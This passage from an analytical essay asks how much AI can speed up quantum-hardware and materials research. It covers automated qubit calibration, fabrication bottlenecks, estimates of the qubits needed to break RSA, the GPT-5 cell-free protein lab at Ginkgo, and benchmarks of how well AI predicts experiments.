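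Much of the agent's skill also came from experts, who supervised every step on a single-qubit device and then helped whenever the agent got stuck on a 16-qubit chip. Smaller language models trained on the same records failed when they had to follow a new procedure for a different chip.

Neutral-atom computers, which hold atoms in place with lasers, need regular calibration because their optical equipment drifts. In *Agent-Based Autonomous Calibration and Control of a Neutral-Atom Quantum Processor* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026), an agent helped maintain one for 90 days. It completed more than 850 tasks, from aligning laser beams with the atoms to adjusting six settings of a two-qubit operation. Conventional software enforced the safety limits on the lasers, and physicists set the goals and handled unfamiliar problems. The trial shows that an agent can do routine maintenance under supervision,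 but it doesn't show how much time the agent saved without a controlled comparison with people.

### From niobium to tantalum on silicon

A better material can raise the best performance that calibration can get from a qubit. *New material platform for superconducting transmon qubits* (2020) reports that the lifetimes of flat transmon qubits had hardly improved for several years, then exceeded 0.3 milliseconds when researchers replaced niobium with tantalum. The tantalum lay on sapphire. If high-purity sapphire loses as little energy as the paper assumes, it would allow lifetimes of more than 30 milliseconds.

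Measurements published in 2023 put the loss in the sapphire at least 130 times as high as that. At the frequency of the best qubit that Bland and colleagues later made, sapphire with that much loss would have limited the lifetime to about half a millisecond. That qubit, which was made on silicon, lasted more than three times as long. In a test on another qubit, single-qubit operations failed about once in 16,000 attempts.

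The idea of switching to silicon depended on a measurement that nobody had in 2020. An AI system that had read every paper published by then would probably have concluded that sapphire was not the problem. It could have made the valuable suggestion of checking the figure, but it couldn't have determined the answer without the new measurement. The silicon result came about two years after that measurement.

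The advance also required a better process. When the vacuum was not clean enough, some of the tantalum grew in the wrong crystal form or reacted with the silicon. The nine chips in the main test came from at most nine batches, and probably fewer, because one wafer yields several chips. That count excludes the batches needed to develop the process.

Bland and colleagues suggest reducing the remaining energy loss by covering the tantalum so that oxide can't form on it. Finding out how well this works will require making new devices.

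### How long a batch takes

A complete batch of qubits takes weeks or months to make, because it needs many steps and often has to wait for machines. Some of the steps are short. The Princeton group heated each wafer for 20 minutes before depositing the tantalum and let it cool for several hours afterwards.

Longer working hours can shorten the wait for new chips. IBM used to make its quantum chips on a research line that ran two shifts a day, five days a week, according to its *Building quantum computers with leading-edge semiconductor fab*. It then moved much of the work to a factory in Albany, New York, that runs day and night. IBM now reports that it has cut the time to build each new processor by at least half, and it credits semi-automated tools. But if the old shifts lasted eight hours, the move raised the working week from 80 hours to 168, and the longer week alone could explain a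 halving.

The factory also lets IBM try several designs in parallel. Bhaskar thinks this is the main influence on how fast a company can improve its devices. In 2025 the quantum company IonQ had only a few designs in production at a time.

Researchers then have to cool the chip, because it can pass every check at room temperature and still fail when cold, according to Laser Focus World's *Quantum computing moves from physics problem to manufacturing problem*. In *Stability studies on subtractively-fabricated CMOS-compatible superconducting transmon qubits* (2025), one set of measurements on a qubit took about one to two minutes, but the chips stayed cold for 7 to 30 days at a time, and ten such periods spanned more than a year. Much of that time was deliberate, because the researchers wanted to see how the qubits changed.

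### Trapped ions and neutral atoms

Atoms of the same isotope are identical, so nobody has to manufacture the qubits in a trapped-ion or neutral-atom computer. An ion computer uses electric fields to hold charged atoms above a chip, and making the chip can involve the long waits that Bhaskar describes. A neutral-atom computer mostly needs lasers, optics and a vacuum chamber. Guo and colleagues used one that can arrange more than 1,000 trapping sites in different patterns without a new chip. Neutral-atom computers therefore need less fabrication than ion computers, but more calibration.

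Trapped ions also make few errors. *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) reports a failure rate of 0.0005% on Quantinuum's Helios processor. *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the processor's logical errors fell about 12-fold on average with each increase in code size. If that factor held for larger codes, nine such increases would make errors a billion times rarer, while the factor of 2.14 from Google's experiment would require 28. The comparison is rough because the two machines used different codes.

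Ivezic thinks speed is now the main constraint on Helios. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) cites an estimate that an ion computer with 20,000 qubits would take 26 days to break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key, the type that protects Bitcoin.

### The seven tests on three kinds of work

| Test | Codes, decoders and circuits | Calibration | Materials and fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
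| Time accounting | Hours or days of computing | Minutes or hours on a finished machine | Weeks or months of making, then days of cooling and measuring |
| Backlog | Many designs that no existing machine is large enough to run | Settings that drift and need regular attention | Probably more designs than production runs |
| Past cheapening | Cheap AI search quickly produced better circuits | Agents cut the time for a large chip several-fold | Longer factory hours probably shortened production at IBM |
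| Foresight | Many of the ingredients were already public | The right settings depend on the individual device | The switch to silicon needed a new measurement of sapphire |
| Stand-in quality | Good, though simulated errors may differ from real ones | Hardly needed, because real trials are fast | Room-temperature checks miss important defects |
| Hit rate | Seven of eight circuit tasks improved on both measures | 108 of 112 qubits | Unknown |
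| Serial depth | Many quick attempts | About six steps per qubit | Several generations of devices |

A lack of insight limits work on codes, decoders and circuits. Existing papers can already contain enough to derive a new result. Google withheld its improved circuits for attacking elliptic-curve keys, but Craig Gidney, who helped produce the best-known estimates for breaking RSA, writes that anyone could have worked them out from the company's earlier publications. One of these, from four months before, explained how to multiply numbers using fewer qubits.

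Calibration was also limited by insight, because its speed depended on expert analysis. As AI agents take over the analysis, measurements and manual work will probably become the main limits. Checking the lines and reconnecting cables already took 1.2 of the 4.7 hours in the 112-qubit test.

It is harder to say what limits materials research. Suppose a project to lengthen coherence takes eight rounds, each with six weeks of fabrication, one of measurement and one of thinking, or 64 weeks in total. Halving the fabrication time would save 24 weeks, the same as avoiding three rounds. Knowing where a qubit loses its energy could plausibly let researchers skip three rounds, but they learn this from measurements. Experiments therefore limited the work on tantalum until the new data on sapphire appeared in 2023. Fabrication is a clearer limit for companies that already know what they want to build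 and have to produce larger processors without defects.

### How an idea can bring a forecast forward

The earlier prediction that fabrication limits quantum hardware is too narrow for forecasting when a quantum computer will solve a particular problem. Kohli thinks better algorithms matter as much to that date as better hardware.

In 2019, the leading estimate was that breaking RSA encryption with a 2,048-bit key would take about 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. By 2025, the estimate was below one million qubits. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* explains that a new method had cut the number of logical qubits from about 6,200 to 1,400, but needed more operations. Both estimates assume a gate error of 0.1%, so the saving did not depend on better devices. People came up with most of the ideas behind this saving, but the AI-designed circuits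 of 2026 save qubits in a similar way.

If the number of qubits in the largest machines doubles at a steady rate, the wait is

years = doubling time × log₂(qubits needed / qubits available)

The table assumes that 1,100 qubits with the required error rate are available now. This is optimistic, because machines with that many qubits don't necessarily achieve that rate.

| Estimate for breaking RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Wait if numbers double every year | Wait if they double every two years |
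|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 million | 14 years | 28 years |
| 2025 | 1 million | 10 years | 20 years |
| Pinnacle design, 2026 | 100,000 | 6.5 years | 13 years |

Cutting the requirement from 20 million qubits to one million brings the date forward by a little over four years at the faster rate and almost nine at the slower one. Estimates for other kinds of hardware are lower. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* estimates 22,593 qubits and a running time of 3.14 days for a type of superconducting qubit that resists one of the two main kinds of error. It also cites an estimate of 10,000 for neutral atoms.

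A design with fewer qubits may still be harder to build. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that each qubit in the Pinnacle design needs connections to ten others, compared with four in a simpler layout, and that the calculation would take nearly a month. It considers a simpler chip with half a million qubits more feasible for attacking elliptic-curve keys. If the extra connections lengthened the doubling time from one year to 18 months, reaching 100,000 Pinnacle qubits would take almost ten years, about as long as reaching a million simpler ones at the original rate.

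## From diagnosis to forecast: automated laboratories and a worked example

The forecasts for breaking RSA assumed that the largest quantum computers keep growing at a steady rate. That rate could rise if AI also ran the laboratories and factories, helped to build more of them or improved their methods. Robots that work all night reduce the time samples spend waiting for people. A second laboratory raises throughput, but someone has to fund and build it first. Shortening a slow step, such as growing a crystal, requires a better process, and finding one usually takes experiments.

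### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced the results of a project in which GPT-5 designed experiments and robots in Boston carried them out. The companies wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria) and cheaper reagents such as salts and sugars. The ingredients affect one another, so the best amounts are hard to work out in advance.

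GPT-5 designed plates with four copies each of 78 mixtures, and software rejected any plate that the robots could not make. The test protein glows green, so an instrument could measure how much each mixture produced, usually after 20 hours. GPT-5 then analysed the results and designed the next round. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures in six months, including 29,527 in the six main rounds. The best mixture made a gram of protein for $422, compared with $698 for the best earlier recipe, which another group had published in August 2025.

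OpenAI concludes in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that iteration is the bottleneck in much of life science. In this project, the biology caused little of the delay. The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each, and the 20-hour incubation took up only 4% of each round. Most of the time must have gone on preparing materials, running dozens of plates and planning the next round, all of which a better-organised laboratory could speed up.

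### How much of the saving came from GPT-5

The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the grams of protein it makes. The earlier recipe cost $1,676 per litre and made 2.4 grams. The new one cost about $1,280 and made 3.04 grams.

Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe. The new mixtures used a sixth less lysate and 42% less DNA, but the people who wrote the protocol, not GPT-5, had set those amounts. If the yield and the other ingredients had stayed the same, this change alone would have cut the cost to about $560 per gram, achieving half of the total saving. This estimate probably overstates the protocol's contribution, because using less lysate and DNA might have lowered the yield if GPT-5 had not found mixtures that compensated. GPT-5 chose the cheaper reagents, whose cost fell from $60 to $26 per gram, but this accounts for only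 $34 of the $276 saved.

The higher yield also had several causes. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when GPT-5 first had internet access, data analysis software and the paper describing the earlier record. Ginkgo also introduced better DNA and better lysate in that round. Smith and colleagues ran no controls with only some of these changes, so nobody can tell which mattered most.

They also did not compare GPT-5 with a standard optimisation algorithm or random mixtures on the same number of plates. There is some evidence that GPT-5's knowledge helped. Before it saw the rival paper, it suggested several of the ingredients that made the rival recipe cheap, including ribose and simpler building blocks for RNA.

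There is less evidence that AI could pick out the best designs before testing them. In the first three rounds, another language model scored GPT-5's designs, and some of the best mixtures came from designs with low scores. In the next two rounds, the team chose at random among the valid designs, and the cost still fell. The most likely explanation is that GPT-5 narrowed the search to sensible ingredients, and many trials then revealed good proportions.

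The result is also narrow, since almost all the work used one protein. When the team tried one of the best mixtures on 12 other proteins, only six were produced in amounts visible in a standard test. The $422 figure comes from small tubes that people filled by hand, and the same mixture made about a tenth as much protein in the robots' plates. Of six mixtures tested both ways, the one with the highest average yield in plates came fifth in tubes, so yields in plates were an imperfect guide to yields in tubes. The figure for the earlier recipe comes from that recipe's own paper, not from a side-by-side comparison.

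People prepared and loaded the reagents, wrote the robots' instructions and replaced ingredients that kept forming solids. Smith and colleagues all work or have worked for the two companies, which paid for the study.

### Gemini and the first-attempt semiconductors

Google has reported a case in which AI seems to have reduced the number of trials needed instead of running more of them. Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, used a Gemini model to write recipes for growing single layers, each a few atoms thick, of the semiconductors molybdenum disulfide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulfide. Such films grow when hot vapours react and settle on a surface, and the right temperatures and gas flows depend on the furnace. Gemini adapted the recipes to the laboratory's equipment within minutes, and all three films grew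 on the first attempt.

According to a Japanese summary by TechFeed, this work normally takes days. People still loaded the samples by hand, and the crystals were smaller and less even than those from fully optimised recipes. Schmidgall does not know whether the recipes would work in other laboratories.

Researchers had made all three materials many times before, so Gemini could draw on a large literature. A less familiar material took far more work. The team wanted a safer way to make an MXene, a layered compound of metal and carbon that chemists usually produce with hazardous etching. After 25 rounds of human feedback, the furnace produced a layered material that resembled the target, but the team has not yet confirmed its atomic structure.

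Growing a film is also only the first step in making a device. *Chips in the Flatland* (2026) describes a simple processor built from molybdenum disulfide. Its makers needed about 130 batches to improve the growth of the film, its transfer to a new surface, the circuit layout and the manufacturing steps. If perfect growth recipes had saved ten of these, they would still have needed about 120.

### What automated laboratories still can't do

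Robots are taking on more delicate work. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Run Robot Lab Creates Graphene and Builds Quantum Devices* (2026) describes a system that handles sheets of carbon one atom thick and corrects its own mistakes with little or no human help. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* describes AI agents that run repeated rounds of molecular design on laboratory robots and have found molecules that bind tightly to cancer targets.

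Google's software keeps a running model of the workbench, including the position of the robot arm and the liquid in each well, and checks for collisions and empty containers before the robot moves. 张 (2026), in *设计、实验、纠错全部自己来*, reports that in one search the system found molecules that seemed better at recognising the protein myoglobin, but a control experiment showed that they did not really recognise it. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Google still describes the system as a research prototype, and people review the designs and supervise the robots.

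The control experiment was important because an automated laboratory can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, gradual drift, contamination and mixed-up samples among the main problems. Much of the skill of running an experiment has also never been written down. Google DeepMind's example is getting a cell line to grow, which scientists learn through years of practice and failure. Even simple physical tasks can be obstacles. Sisson reports that the A-Lab's team once had to attach a fake finger to a machine so that the robots could start it.

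The cost of automation depends on the field. A basic pipetting robot starts at $15,950, according to qte77's *Building a Trustworthy Agent Loop for a Physical Lab*, so a biology laboratory can automate some work cheaply. Chip factories need far more expensive machines. Companies are also trying to automate equipment that laboratories already own. The start-up Medra has raised $52 million, and its chief executive says its robots can operate more than 75% of the instruments scientists use, according to R&D World's *Benchling bets lab automation can ground AI co-scientists in the physical world*.

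Automation helps least where the delay is biological. A robot can start the next protein test as soon as a 20-hour incubation ends, even overnight, but it can't make mice age faster.

### A worked forecast for a device field

Suppose device-making researchers need eight rounds to reach their goal. Each round takes two months of thinking, three of fabrication and one of measurement, so the project takes 48 months. The table adds three improvements in turn, the last based on a factory that works longer hours.

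| Cumulative change | Rounds | Months per round | Total months | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 | 48 | 1 |
| Thinking becomes ten times as fast | 8 | 4.2 | 33.6 | 1.43 |
| Better choices halve the number of rounds | 4 | 4.2 | 16.8 | 2.86 |
| Fabrication falls from three months to two | 4 | 3.2 | 12.8 | 3.75 |

Faster fabrication saves four months in the last row. It would have saved eight if the project still needed eight rounds, but with fewer rounds there are fewer fabrication runs to speed up.

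In the original project, halving the fabrication time would save 12 months, the same as avoiding two rounds. The field is therefore insight-limited only if better choices can avoid more than two rounds.

The calculation assumes that the laboratory spends nothing extra on making more devices at once. If it spent the money saved on thinking on larger batches, as in Jones's model, it might need fewer rounds.

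### Which input matters most

A forecaster won't know any of these inputs exactly, so the next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their values in the last row above. The ranges are guesses, and a real forecast would base them on the seven tests.

| Input | Pessimistic value | Optimistic value | Range of speedups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of thinking | 3 times as fast | 100 times as fast | 3.3 to 4.0 |
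| Measurement time | 1.5 months | 0.5 months | 3.2 to 4.4 |
| Fabrication time | 3 months | 1 month | 2.9 to 5.5 |
| Number of rounds | 7 | 3 | 2.1 to 5.0 |

The number of rounds has the largest effect, closely followed by fabrication time. The AI's thinking speed hardly matters, even though it has by far the widest range. Once thinking takes less than a week per round, making it faster saves little time.

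Taking all the pessimistic values together gives a speedup of 1.3, and taking all the optimistic ones gives 10.5. Both are unlikely, because every guess would have to be wrong in the same direction. A more useful range comes from combining just the two most important inputs:

| | 1 month of fabrication | 2 months | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 rounds** | 7.3 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| **4 rounds** | 5.5 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
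| **7 rounds** | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

Suppose each input has a 40% chance of taking its middle value and a 30% chance of taking each of the other two. If the inputs are independent, the speedup has a median of about 3.8 and an 82% chance of being between 2.1 and 5.5. They may not be independent, since an AI system that is good at choosing designs may also be good at improving the factory's process. In that case, very small and very large speedups are both more likely.

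### How well AI predicts experiments

AI can save rounds of experiments only if it can predict something about a result before anyone runs the experiment. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SciPredict* with 405 physics, chemistry and biology experiments from studies published after March 2025. They gave 15 language models a description of each experiment and asked for the outcome. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%.

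The experts were much better than the models at knowing when to trust their own predictions. They were correct about 5% of the time when they thought an outcome was impossible to predict without the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they thought it was easy. The models were correct about 20% of the time, however confident they were. A laboratory could therefore rely on an expert, but not on these models, to decide which experiments to skip.

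Even 80% accuracy is too low for skipping many rounds in a row. If researchers skip four rounds and each prediction has an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is 41%. At 95% accuracy it would be 81%. But researchers don't always need to predict the exact result. To choose which device to make next, they only need to rank the candidates better than before, as in drug screening.

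Ranking may also be easier to learn. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained small models on 11,488 pairs of AI research ideas with known results to predict which idea in a pair would score higher on a benchmark. The trained models outperformed much larger general-purpose models. Prediction may be easier in some other fields too. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper by Ashokkumar and colleagues, who found that language models can predict the results of social science experiments.

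*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions based on 4,760 scientific results from January 2024 to March 2026. On results from after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 picked the right technical approach from four options 79% of the time. But when asked whether a described advance would happen by a certain date, it was right only 49% of the time, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%.

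The models also predicted dates that were too late, by an average of nine and a half months for GPT-5.4. For example, GPT-5.4 expected one finding about opioid drugs in November 2029, but it appeared in December 2025. Part of this bias probably comes from how Wu and colleagues chose the questions. They asked for dates only for advances that had happened by March 2026, which left out equally plausible advances that hadn't happened yet. Even a well-calibrated forecaster would look too pessimistic on such a list.

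Giving the models more of the earlier literature improved their forecasts but did not remove the problem. Newer models have since overtaken the ones used in both studies, so the scores may be out of date. Forecasters can rerun the tests on the latest models to update their guess about how many rounds AI can save.

### Common forecasting errors

Treating the number of mixtures tested as progress is a common mistake. OpenAI estimates that an automated laboratory can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens, roughly a 100-fold rise in throughput. In the Ginkgo experiment, the cost of the protein fell by a factor of 1.65. That is a good result, but a forecaster who measured progress by the number of mixtures would have expected a much larger fall.

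People also mistake a speedup in one task for a speedup in the whole field. Suppose writing a recipe for a thin film takes three days, and growing and examining the film takes four. If AI writes the recipe in ten minutes, that task is more than 400 times as fast, but the full round only shrinks from seven days to about four.

A related mistake is to multiply speedups that apply to different parts of the work. In the example, thinking became ten times as fast, the number of rounds halved and fabrication became 1.5 times as fast. Multiplying these gives 30, but the real speedup was 3.75, because thinking had taken only a third of each round and fabrication only half.

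Today's constraint can also change. Tomašev and colleagues expect physical testing to stay a bottleneck without major investment in scientific infrastructure. That investment has started in some fields. For example, R&D World reports that Lila Sciences has raised $235 million to build what it calls "AI Science Factories".

However, new capacity takes time to arrive. In the example with faster thinking and eight rounds, suppose a new production line opens after three rounds and cuts fabrication from three months to one. The project then takes 23.6 months, compared with 33.6 without the new line and 17.6 if the line had been ready from the start. If better choices have cut the project to four rounds, the line is ready only for the last round and saves two months.
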